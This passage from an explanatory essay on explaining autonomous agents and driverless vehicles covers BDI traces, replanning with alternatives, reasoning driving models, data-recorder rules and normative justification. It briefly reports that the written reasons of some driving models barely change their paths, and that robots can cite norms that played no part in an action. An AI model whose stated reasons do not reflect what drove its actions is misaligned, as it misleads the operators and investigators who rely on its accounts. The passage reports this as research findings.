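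His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The plain question "why did you get your own card?" produces six factors. If the questioner adds "instead of a colleague's card", only two remain:

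| Factor | Kind | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The algorithm uses the foil to select which factors to include in the explanation. The wish for kitchen coffee explains getting either card equally well, so it can't explain the choice between them. The algorithm therefore removes goals and conditions that lie above both options in the tree and keeps the factors that decided the choice where the two branches separate. If the questioner names no foil, the algorithm finds all the valid ones and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them.

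Winikoff tested contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. This matters for a rover whose mission might involve hundreds of decisions.

The filter can also remove information the user needs. In an evaluation with 104 people, participants preferred contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios and full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one of the failures, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The software used throwing the pancake as the foil, so the answer left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that participants had never expected the robot to throw it. He recommends ensuring that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user name it.

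### "Why can't you?"

A trace covers what the agent did, but an inspector may also want to know what it would refuse to do. The Explainer needs the dry run to answer that. When the inspector asks about Waypoint X, which is too close to a storage drum, the Explainer sends the agent the instruction "go to X". The agent finds the matching plan and tests its conditions. The distance condition fails, and the agent reports this to the Explainer instead of sending a command to the wheels.

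An agent designed only to act probably can't do this without changes. Engineers have to modify its reasoning cycle so that the Explainer can trigger it for one instruction and detect what blocks the plan. They can also then run the test in simulation before connecting the software to a robot that could hit something.

A dry run uses the agent's present beliefs. If the operator asks at noon why the rover couldn't reach B at 10:42, and someone has since moved the obstacle, the dry run may show that the rover can reach B. The Explainer would first have to restore the agent's beliefs from 10:42, which is another use for the stored trace.

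Dry runs also test one instruction at a time, so an inspector who tries fifty forbidden waypoints learns only about those fifty. BDI agents allow a stronger check because their plans are explicit. Luckcuck and colleagues point to a program called a *model checker* that exhaustively examines agents written in GWENDOLEN, a BDI programming language. It could prove, for instance, that the agent never chooses a waypoint it *believes* to be too close to a drum, although the agent could still choose one that is too close if its map is wrong.

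### Forcing the alternative and counting the cost

The trace shows that an obstacle made the rover drop its plan, but not how much worse the outcome would have been with B. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, can calculate this afterwards.

In Krarup and colleagues' method, the user asks a contrastive question, which suggests an alternative (the foil) to what the planner chose. The software turns the foil into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem and runs the same planner again. This produces a hypothetical plan that contains what the user suggested. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) defines the comparison between the original and hypothetical plans as a list of the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost.

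Suppose the rover has just left A when it detects the obstacle, and it still needs readings at B, C and D. The direct aisle from A to B normally takes 2 minutes but is now blocked, and the detour takes 7. The other travel times are 4 minutes from A to C, 8 from A to D, 5 between B and C, 2 between B and D, and 6 between C and D.

| Plan | Order | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, with the aisle clear | A, B, D, C | 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 min |
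| New plan, with the aisle blocked | A, C, B, D | 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 min |
| Best plan if the rover must visit B first | A, B, D, C | 7 + 2 + 6 = 15 min |

The operator asks, "Why did you go to C first and not B?" The software adds the constraint that the first waypoint must be B, and the planner finds the 15-minute route. Compared with the new plan, this route keeps the leg from B to D, removes the legs from A to C and from C to B, and adds the long way from A to B and the leg from D to C. It takes 15 − 11 = 4 minutes longer. The answer might be: "Going to B first would take four minutes longer, because the direct aisle is blocked."

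She can then narrow the question by also asking for C to be visited before D. The route becomes A, B, C, D, which takes 7 + 5 + 6 = 18 minutes, seven more than the rover's plan. Krarup and colleagues see explanation as this kind of negotiation. It ends when the user accepts the explanation or one of the hypothetical plans, and she may still be convinced that her own plan is better.

The alternative an operator asks about is sometimes better than the planner's own plan. This can't happen if the planner always finds the fastest plan, because adding a constraint can only remove options. But planners often settle for a plan that is merely good enough. Suppose the rover's planner chose the route A, C, D, B, which takes 12 minutes. If the operator asks why D comes before B, forcing the opposite order produces an 11-minute route, which is one minute shorter and shows her that the original plan was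 flawed.

This differs from the record of alternatives that Langley and colleagues ask for. The planner may not have considered going to B first until the operator brought it up. The four-minute difference shows that the rover's choice was better according to its own model, not that the rover compared the two routes at the time. Krarup and colleagues say that their explanations don't directly address how the planner works. They also assume that the user and the planner share essentially the same actions, objects, goal and starting state. If the obstacle is really a shadow, replanning with the same false belief will still produce a four-minute difference.

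### Driving models that write a reason

Many recent driving systems have no separate planner to run again. Engineers train them end to end, so one set of networks learns to turn sensor data directly into motion. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and produces both words and a path for the vehicle.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a driving system that writes a reason before it plans a path. A network trained on images and text receives the camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, then writes a short account of what the vehicle should do and why. A second network, the "action expert", then produces about six seconds of acceleration and steering, which determine the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access to the first network's internal data for the images, the past motion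 and the written reason together. Nothing here forces the path to depend on the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) both found that changing the text hardly changed the path while the model still had images of the road.

#### Where the reasons come from

Alpamayo-R1 learned to write reasons from about 700,000 labelled video segments, which NVIDIA calls the Chain of Causation dataset. Earlier datasets contained many remarks like "be cautious" or "it is sunny", which don't explain any particular manoeuvre. NVIDIA therefore required labellers to choose from a closed list of decisions, with at most one about speed and one about steering. The list includes an "out-of-lane nudge", which means briefly crossing the lane line to get round a blockage, as the shuttle did to pass the van.

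Human labellers first watched the two seconds before the decision and listed whatever might have influenced it. They saw the next six seconds only after making this list, then picked the decision and wrote the reason, using only factors from the list plus any route instruction or traffic rule. This order stopped them from citing a pedestrian who appeared after the decision as the reason for braking. They also had to prefer the immediate cause. If the car stopped behind another car at a red light, the label should mention the car in front, not the light.

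People labelled or checked about a tenth of the data. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest, using the vehicle's later path as an extra clue. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade a sample of the automatic labels, and those grades matched human grades 92% of the time.

The labels are an observer's best guess at why the driver braked or steered, because nobody asks the driver. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), which describes another driving model, acknowledges that the same motion can have different causes, so its pipeline infers candidate reasons from the scene and keeps the one that fits best. If a driver slowed down to look for a house number, the label would probably say that she slowed for the parked cars.

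#### Training and results

NVIDIA trained the model in three stages. In the first, it learned to output paths, and in the second, it learned to imitate the labelled reasons together with the paths. The report acknowledges that the model still had several weaknesses after these two stages. It could mention causes that were not in the scene, or write that it would stop and then accelerate, but produce a path that stopped and never moved again.

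The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that score well. A larger reasoning model graded each written reason from 0 to 5 against the label. A simple program gave one point for consistency if the manoeuvre in the text matched the path, and none if it didn't. A further score penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. The table shows the results for a small version of the model:

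| Training | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Consistency of text and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for reasons, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good reasons. The reasons improved a lot, but they matched the vehicle's path less often than before. Adding the consistency reward solved this. But that reward compares manoeuvres and ignores causes, so "nudging left because of the van" and "nudging left because of the cyclist" would earn the same reward. Other developers use a similar method. *WorkDrive* (2026), which covers roadworks, also trains a model on written reasons and then rewards it when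 its stated intention matches its path.

NVIDIA reports that writing reasons also improves the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. The rate of close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error. But good driving may not require the text. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model that scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator. It has 68 million parameters, far too few to include a language model like Alpamayo's, whose smallest version has 500 million.

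Generating the text also takes time, accounting for 70 of the 99 milliseconds Alpamayo-R1 needed to produce a path on NVIDIA's test hardware. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a newer model for use inside vehicles, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which generates a reason only when one is needed. This saves computing power in routine driving but leaves gaps for an operator who relies on the text as a record. If the model treated passing a parked van as routine, there might be no written reason for the manoeuvre the cyclist asks about.

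Even when the text is there, it contains much less than a BDI trace. It gives a decision and the factors in its favour but no rejected options, so the shuttle's operator could not tell from it whether the model had evaluated waiting as an option. It also contains no explicit plan or cost to which someone could add a constraint before rerunning the planner.

### The objection about perception

An engineer might object that the BDI rover is less explainable than it looks. Luckcuck and colleagues deliberately limit neural networks to narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. The rover can therefore fully explain why it avoids obstacles, but not why it mistook a shadow for one. If many of its mistakes start in perception, the trace covers the part of the system that least needs explaining.

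The literature on driving supports part of this objection. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) note in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that most research on explainable AI deals with single networks, and only a handful of studies deal with a whole goal-based system such as a vehicle. Explanations of the vehicle's behaviour have to cover perception and localisation as well as planning and control. Users also ask about perception. In Wachowiak and colleagues' collection, 6.4% of questions were of the type "how did you know?", for example how the robot can tell clean dishes from dirty ones.

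The trace can go one step further down, to why the robot held a belief. In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020), a simulated robot that stacks objects answers questions such as "Why did you believe the white block was on the green can?" by building a proof of the belief from its stored knowledge. This works well for beliefs that the robot inferred from other beliefs, but the proof eventually reaches something the robot observed and can go no further. The rover's trace also ends at an observation, "solid object 1.8 m ahead".

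So the objection is right that a trace doesn't explain errors of perception, but the trace can still help locate them. If the operator sees a shadow in the attached picture, she knows that the rule about obstacles worked and that the fault lies in the sensor or the software that interprets its data. Engineers can then examine that component with post hoc methods such as heat maps, instead of searching the whole system.

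Missed objects are harder to explain than falsely detected ones, because they leave nothing in the trace to check. Suppose the shuttle used a BDI agent and its cameras had failed to detect the cyclist. The answer to "why didn't you wait for her?" would be that the agent believed the opposite lane was clear and had no belief about a cyclist. This would be true and would point the investigator to perception, but it would not explain why the cameras missed her.

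Replacing the agent with an end-to-end model would not solve this. Such a model has no separate entry for "opposite lane clear" that an investigator could compare with the video. Its labels are used to train it to mention only the factors that matter for the decision, so if its written reason omits the cyclist, the investigator can't tell from the text whether the network failed to register her or registered her and left her out.

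## Location: where and when it acted, and which part of the system decided

When a shuttle's cameras miss a cyclist, an investigator has to find out where the shuttle was at that moment and where in the software the detection failed. A map and a clock help establish the shuttle's position, but to locate the software failure she needs a record of what each component passed to the next, which few laws require.

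### Three answers to "where"

Suppose the shuttle crossed the centre line outside a bakery. Its *position on the earth* might be 52.2053° north, 0.1218° east. People would describe the *place* as "next to the parked van, on the wrong side of the road". The *component* that produced the action would be the planner, which rated passing the van above waiting.

Coordinates given to four decimal places are less exact than they look. One step in the fourth decimal place of latitude is about 11 metres, which is wider than most two-lane streets, so the shuttle could have been in either lane or on the pavement.

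Software needs a map to translate a vehicle's coordinates into a description such as "in the left lane". If a road crew has repainted the centre line since the map was made, the software can report the wrong lane even when the coordinates are correct. Many legally important locations are defined by such descriptions, including lanes, pedestrian crossings and the edge of the operational design domain (the places and conditions in which a system is meant to operate). A shuttle ten metres outside its approved area is in the wrong place even if the road there looks the same.

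Neither coordinates nor a description of the place identifies the component that caused an action. A shuttle can be in the wrong lane because of a fault in its cameras, planner or steering, and its position on the road would be the same in each case.

### From a route log to a sentence

In *Verbalization* (2016), Stephanie Rosenthal, Sai Selvaraj and Manuela Veloso worked on turning a robot's positions into descriptions. Their robots, called CoBots, are wheeled machines that run errands in Carnegie Mellon University's buildings. When a CoBot arrives at an office door, people there can't see how it got there. Its log records the route as a series of points that few people in the building could read.

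The program starts from the route and a map labelled with offices, corridors, lifts and other landmarks. It chooses a vocabulary, attaches the matching information to the route, and selects the part the listener wants to hear about. It then divides this part into segments, fills in a sentence template for each, and joins the sentences.

Three settings control the result. *Abstraction* sets the vocabulary and has four levels. For an invented trip from a lift to a kitchen, they would produce something like this:

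| Level | Vocabulary | What the robot might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points on the map | "I went from (2, 3) to (2, 15) to (8, 15)." |
| 2 | Distances and angles | "I drove 12 metres, turned 90 degrees and drove 6 metres." |
| 3 | Turns and straight stretches | "I went straight, turned right and went straight." |
| 4 | Landmarks | "I went from the lift along the corridor to the kitchen." |

*Specificity* sets how much detail the robot gives. The shortest version states only the start, the end and the total distance or time, a summary adds more of the route, and a detailed narrative has a sentence for each stretch between turns. Rosenthal and colleagues use *locality* for the setting that limits the account to part of the route, such as one floor or the area around one landmark.

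People don't think in terms of settings, so a follow-up paper, *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2016), collected examples of how people ask for more or less detail and used them to train a model that converts a request into a change of settings.

The same settings would suit the shuttle. A passenger might want landmarks and a summary, such as "We passed a van outside the bakery." An investigator would want points on the map and a detailed narrative, limited to the half-minute around the braking.

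The method's weakness is that every sentence depends on the robot's estimate of its position. If a CoBot's estimate is half a metre out, "along the corridor" is still true. For the shuttle, the same error can make the account wrong about whether a wheel was over the line, and the template's wording would be equally definite either way. The account also covers only the route, so the cyclist would learn that the shuttle had crossed to her side of the road, but not why.

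### What a driverless vehicle has to record

An explanation can include the route a vehicle took only if the vehicle kept the data. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, points out that without a human driver, the system could have the only first-hand record of a collision.

The European Union's rules for vehicles like the shuttle are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, as well as automated parking. Point 9 of its Annex II lists 17 occurrences that the driving system must record. They include switching the system on or off, requests to and from a remote operator, the start and end of emergency operation, a detected collision, a failure, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing. *Commission Implementing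 Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change this list.

For each occurrence, the system stores:

- a flag that identifies it
- the reason for it, "as appropriate"
- the date
- the position in GPS coordinates
- the time in hours, minutes and seconds, accurate to within one second.

It must also be clear which software version was running. The regulation doesn't define what counts as a reason or when one is appropriate, so a manufacturer could perhaps comply by recording a code for "obstacle ahead". That is much less than the stored reasons that IEEE 7001 specifies at level 4 for accident investigators.

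The system has to store a lane crossing only if it happens in the 30 seconds before an emergency operation, a detected collision, an aborted lane change or a signal that triggers the vehicle's crash recorder. The shuttle's crossing should have been stored, because the shuttle braked hard for the cyclist soon afterwards. But if its cameras had missed her and it had driven on, the crossing might not have been stored. There would have been no emergency operation, and no collision to detect because she fell without touching the shuttle.

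Once the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which the regulation equates to six months of use, so if a cyclist complains after eight months, the entries may be gone.

Section 1g of Germany's current Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909) requires the vehicle's keeper to store 13 categories of data. For a shuttle, the keeper would usually be the operating company. The categories include the vehicle's position, identification number, speed and acceleration, the weather, the state of the lights, the quality of the data connection, and commands sent from outside. The duty applies when the remote supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near-accidents, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when its operation is disrupted.

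The two lists would give an investigator different material about the shuttle:

| | EU regulation, Annex II, point 9 | German Road Traffic Act, section 1g |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the line | Stored if it shortly precedes one of the listed events | Stored if it counts as an unplanned lane change or swerve, or leads to a near-accident |
| Hard braking for the cyclist | Stored as the start of emergency operation | Stored as a near-accident |
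| Position | GPS coordinates | Position data |
| Speed | Not listed | Listed |
| Software version | Listed | Listed |
| Reason for the action | "As appropriate" | Not listed |
| Which part acted | Description of any failure | What triggered a safety system |
| Camera images | Not listed | Not listed |

The near-accident rule makes the German list more useful to someone who was hurt without being hit, but the investigator would have to infer the shuttle's reasons from its movements.

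#### The UN regulation

In June, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved a third set of rules, the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The main text for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals is draft Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

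The regulation calls its recorder a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares it to an aircraft's black box. The recorder keeps two kinds of data, according to the *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. It logs time-stamped events, such as activation, leaving the operational design domain and falling back to a safe state. It also stores a time series of measurements taken around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. The contents of this guidance later moved into an annex to the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

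A correction from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. The working group also agreed on definitions for recording "detected objects", as notes of its February meeting on GlobalAutoRegs show. An investigator who has both records can compare what was in front of the vehicle with what the software detected. The data-recording specifications were still changing shortly before the vote, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* shows.

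What the recorder keeps then depends on the trigger, which is difficult to choose for heavy vehicles, possibly including large shuttles. OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and European suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for time-series data that a vehicle has to keep for months. They favour a detected collision combined with some other trigger. Their worry about storage is reasonable, because buses brake hard fairly often. But a shuttle whose recorder reacts only to collisions would keep no pictures of a cyclist who fell a metre in front of it. The working group has put near-misses on the agenda for its next phase, starting with a definition.

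In 2022 the responsible UN working party agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and show when the automated system was in control, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Using the data to settle liability was permitted but was not the goal. This helps explain why the lists cover the system's state much better than its reasons.

### What one second does to a position

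The EU's time limit allows a timestamp to be up to one second early or late. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 50,000 ÷ 3,600 = 13.9 metres in a second, so a timestamp within the limit leaves a stretch of nearly 28 metres in which the recorded event could have happened.

Suppose the log records that emergency operation started at 12:00:05. A bakery's security camera, with an accurate clock, shows the shuttle's front bumper level with the back of the van at that time. The van is 6 metres long and the shuttle is 5, so the shuttle has to travel 11 metres to get from behind the van to completely past it. An error of 14 metres is enough to confuse those two positions. The shuttle might still have pulled in behind the van if it began braking before reaching it, but if it began only after passing the van, it had been driving towards the cyclist the whole way. At 25 km/h the error shrinks to 7 metres,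 which is enough to confuse "behind the van" with "alongside it".

The uncertainty about the cyclist is larger, because she was moving too. If she was riding towards the shuttle at 20 km/h, the gap between them was closing at 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second. Say the camera shows a gap of 30 metres at 12:00:05. If the shuttle really started braking a second earlier, the gap was about 49 metres, and if it started a second later, about 11.

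Whether this matters depends on the distance the shuttle needed. The European Commission's regulation assumes a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² for vehicles with standing passengers in scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists. Ignoring the short delay before the brakes take effect, the shuttle needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) = 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h. That takes 2.3 seconds, in which the cyclist covers another 13 metres if she doesn't slow down, so the shuttle needed a gap of about 29 metres. A log that meets the EU standard is compatible both with a gap of 49 metres, which would have let the shuttle brake more gently, and with one of 11 metres, which was far too short.

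The recorded GPS position narrows this down, but the regulation doesn't specify how accurate it must be. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres between buildings, and a traffic lane is about three metres wide. The shuttle's localisation software may estimate the shuttle's position far more precisely by matching sensor readings to a map, but point 9 doesn't require it to store that estimate.

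If security video shows the brake lights coming on, an investigator can reduce the timing error by matching that frame to the log entry for emergency braking and shifting the other entries by the same amount. This works if the shuttle's clock was off by a constant amount, though the log's times are still rounded to whole seconds. On an empty road with no camera, she would have nothing to align the log with. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to preserve the order of events that share a timestamp, so she can be sure that the crossing came before the braking, even if she can't tell how long before.

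Time series avoid much of this problem. In March 2026, the UN group working on crash recorders chose a rate of ten samples a second, rather than two, for a set of new requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry had objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the detail for accident reconstruction. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 6.9 metres between samples at two a second, which is more than the length of the van, and 1.4 metres at ten a second.

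### Tracing a fault to a component

Once the investigator knows where the shuttle was, she can look for the part of the software that sent it there. Many driving systems pass information through a chain of stages. *Perception* turns sensor data into a list of objects. *Prediction* estimates where each object will go next. *Planning* chooses a path, and *control* converts that path into steering and braking. If the vehicle stores each stage's output, the investigator can compare each one in turn with what really happened.

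| Faulty stage | What the investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Perception | The cyclist is visible in the camera images but missing from the list of objects |
| Prediction | She is on the list, but the software expected her to turn off before the van |
| Planning | The software expected her to ride straight on, and the planner chose a path into her way regardless |
| Control | The planner ordered the brakes on in time, but they came on late |

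The fault is probably in the first stage that received good information and passed on bad information. To confirm this, engineers can correct that stage's output and run the later stages again. If they add the cyclist to the list of objects and the planner now waits behind the van, her absence from the list was enough to explain the crossing. If the planner still crosses, it would have endangered her even if the cameras had been repaired.

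This works only for the first moments, until the re-run shuttle behaves differently from the real one. After that, the recorded traffic no longer fits, because the recording doesn't show how the cyclist would have reacted to a waiting shuttle. Engineers then need to simulate her behaviour, and the quality of the result depends on the quality of that simulation.

Localisation is a difficult case because several stages use its output. If the shuttle's estimate of its own position is wrong, it can detect the cyclist correctly and still place her in the wrong part of the road. The logged position contains the same error, but an investigator can find it by checking the camera images against fixed objects such as kerbs and lamp posts.

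Sometimes no single component is at fault. Suppose the parked van hid the cyclist until the last moment. Perception correctly reported no cyclist, because none was visible, and the planner correctly applied its rule to the list it received. The mistake lies in the interface between them, which treated "nothing detected" as "nothing there". A method that looks for the first wrong output would probably identify perception as the fault, and engineers might fit better cameras even though the van would still block their view. The useful repair is to have perception report which areas it cannot see and have the planner treat them as possibly occupied.

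The records the law requires don't support most of this work. The EU list includes descriptions of failures, but the system can describe only the failures it detects. A camera that misses a cyclist may be working properly. The regulation places missed detections under "operational safety", separately from malfunctions, so the log could show no failure on the day of the fall. The UN rules are more useful, because the recorded images and detected objects would let an investigator check perception. To separate the role of prediction from that of planning, she would also need the forecasts and the options that the planner rejected. Some researchers have proposed an "ethical black box" that would store a robot's internal decisions as well as its sensor data.

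Manufacturers may have to do this kind of tracing before a vehicle goes on sale. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from May, calls for a root cause analysis of any collision involving the system during the manufacturer's real-world tests. Engineers can store as much data as they like during testing, so the limits on recorders matter less.

### When there is only one component

An end-to-end network computes numbers at every layer, but it produces no list of objects for an investigator to check. No layer is dedicated to detecting cyclists, and none passes a forecast to a planner. The investigator can see the network's inputs and outputs, but can trace a bad path only to the network as a whole.

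In October 2026, Japan raised this with the UN group on automated driving. Its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists three concerns: it is hard to see how such systems decide, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find root causes after accidents. It proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. The group that will take over this work has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

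Reproducing a decision is difficult because engineers need the exact version of the network, which the EU rules help with, and the exact input. If the recorder compresses the images, the network won't receive quite the same picture the second time. If the network also uses images from half a minute earlier, the UN rules' seven seconds of images before a trigger won't be enough.

Engineers can still test whether the cyclist affected the path by removing her from the recorded images and running the network again. If the path stays the same, her presence in the images made no difference to it. If it changes, the network responded to her, though perhaps too weakly. This test locates the problem in a part of the input but doesn't identify a part of the software, because an unchanged path could mean that the network never detected her or that it detected her and expected her to stop.

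Some developers add outputs to an end-to-end network that display detected objects or expected movements. If the display showed nothing where a cyclist had been, the network probably missed the cyclist. This would not be proof, because the network might use different internal signals to display objects and to plan its path. In a modular system, the list of detected objects is good evidence because the planner relies on that list alone.

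The missing boundaries can matter less for repairs than for explanations. Engineers can collect more scenes with oncoming cyclists, retrain the network and test whether it now waits. The European Commission's regulation defines a "unit" as the smallest division of the system that an assessment treats as one thing for identification, analysis or replacement. A single network would naturally count as one unit. Naming the network as the part that decided would then be accurate, but it would not help the cyclist understand the decision or show the investigator where to look next.

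### The privacy objection

A record detailed enough to locate a vehicle also locates the people in it. Positions and times from a private car reveal where its owner lives, works and sees a doctor. This privacy concern is weaker for a shuttle with twenty passengers on a fixed route, but fourteen seconds of camera images can include the faces of bystanders who never chose to travel in it.

Regulators have gone furthest in acting on the objection with the ordinary *event data recorder*, which saves a car's speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The UN rules, as published on EUR-Lex, exclude location, date and time, the vehicle's identification number and information about the driver from the recorded data. A 2026 proposal to adapt the rules to automated vehicles, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), keeps these exclusions and extends the one for driver information to cover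 any user.

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles combine the two kinds of record. Someone reading out the crash recorder must also be able to retrieve the driving system's occurrence flags from the preceding 30 seconds or more. The flags must omit the date, the timestamp and anything else that identifies the vehicle, its user or its owner. Each flag instead comes with the interval between it and the crash recorder's trigger. For the shuttle, the data might show that an intentional lane crossing began six seconds before the trigger and emergency operation began two seconds before it.

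This is a sensible compromise for many purposes, because the intervals preserve the order and spacing of events, which researchers need to study how such crashes develop. But an investigator can't match the printout to the bakery's video by clock time, or use it to check whether the sun was low or which street the shuttle was in. The driving system's main store still holds the date, time and position, but access to it depends on other EU and national law.

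Germany keeps the identifying data and restricts who may use them. The manufacturer must explain the privacy settings to the keeper in plain language and offer choices about how the vehicle stores and transmits data. The federal motor transport authority must delete the data it collects once it no longer needs them, and no later than three years after the vehicle goes out of service. Someone with a legal claim after an accident can demand from the keeper the stored data that the claim requires. The guidance on the UN regulation also tends towards controlling access. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes data that remain retrievable through a publicly documented interface, with restrictions on who can see the activation and deactivation timestamps.

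For an injured cyclist, restricted access is better than deletion. She already knows the date and the street, so removing them from the printout protects nobody's privacy and makes it harder to prove that the printout concerns her accident. Deletion makes more sense for large collections that go to researchers or insurers, who don't need to know whose journey they are studying. A drawback of the German approach is that she has to ask the keeper, often the company she is claiming against. Unless an authority has already requested a copy, the keeper may hold the only one.

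## Ethical basis: by what rule or value the action was permitted

With good records, an investigator can tell the injured cyclist where the shuttle was and that its planner chose to pass the van. The cyclist may still want to know why the shuttle was allowed on her side of the road. If the operating company replies that passing scored best among the planner's options, she learns how the software chose, but has no reason to think that it chose well or that anyone considered oncoming cyclists when setting the scoring rules.

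### Explaining an action and justifying it

Philosophers separate *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His reason fully explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without any risk to the patients who receive donated blood.

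An action can also have a good justification that played no part in producing it. American appeals courts generally review the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and don't try to find out what actually led the judge to the decision. Babic and colleagues want people to assess AI decisions in a similar way.

Citing a rule or value to justify an action becomes risky when the robot itself gives the explanation. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that apologises for hurting someone and adds that it was just trying to help. The listener will assume that a norm of helping guided the robot. If nothing in its software corresponds to helping, the paper calls such explanations "crass and manipulative". A lawyer for the operating company could acceptably write "The traffic code allows this manoeuvre", but a robot that says "I crossed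 because the traffic code allows it" is also making a claim about what caused its action, which may be false.

Arnold and colleagues want robots to include norms in their explanations. For example, a robot that sits still when its battery is low, instead of driving to its charger, looks broken until someone learns that a child is in the way and that the robot must not risk hitting her.

### Justified agency

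In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) extended his earlier work with colleagues on explainable agency to include norms. He describes a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and even drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards he explains that his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic law or politeness. His explanation consists almost entirely of the norms he broke and the one that outranked them.

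Langley says an agent has *normative agency* if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. These include customs, such as letting faster cars pass, as well as laws. An agent has *justified agency* if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. He suggests that an agent that can follow norms and explain its actions will need no further machinery to justify them. If engineers store norms in the same form as goals, the software that retrieves a goal, such as "I had to reach the next stop", should also be able to retrieve a norm, such as "I must not cross a solid line".

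He acknowledges that this hypothesis could be wrong, because norms may call for richer explanations than goals do. To test it, he proposes building the two abilities separately, merging them, and checking in a driving simulator whether the combined agent gives acceptable justifications.

Such an agent might struggle with a case like the hospital drive, where the norm against running red lights still applied but the driver gave it less weight than his friend's life. To reason as he did, an agent needs norms whose importance varies with the situation, a way to trade them off, and some representation of mitigating factors. If the shuttle stored only "line crossed, exception applied", it could not explain itself as the driver could, because it would have no record of what it had weighed the exception against.

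### Principles that filter the options

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) presents a more formal proposal. Its example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients and must sometimes recharge its battery. Patients can't tell the robot how urgent a request is, because they might exaggerate. When one calls, the robot knows only how probable each kind of request is, from a glass of water to resuscitation. It can either answer the call or recharge.

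In this framework, a principle takes a state of the world and returns the options that are permissible in it. For example, one principle permits only answering the request if it is urgent, and another permits only recharging if the request isn't urgent and the battery won't last for the job and the trip back. Designers rank the principles, and the highest-ranking one that applies determines which options are permissible. If several principles tie for the highest rank, an option has to satisfy all of them. A robot with perfect knowledge would filter its options this way and then choose the most useful one left.

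The urgency of the request is unknown to the robot, so it builds an argument for each possible case. Each argument contains the case, the principle that applies to it and the options that the principle permits. An argument's strength is the probability of its case multiplied by the importance of its principle. For each option, the robot adds the strengths of the arguments for it to the option's expected usefulness for the robot's own goals, then picks the option with the highest total. It stores all the arguments so that someone can later derive an explanation from them.

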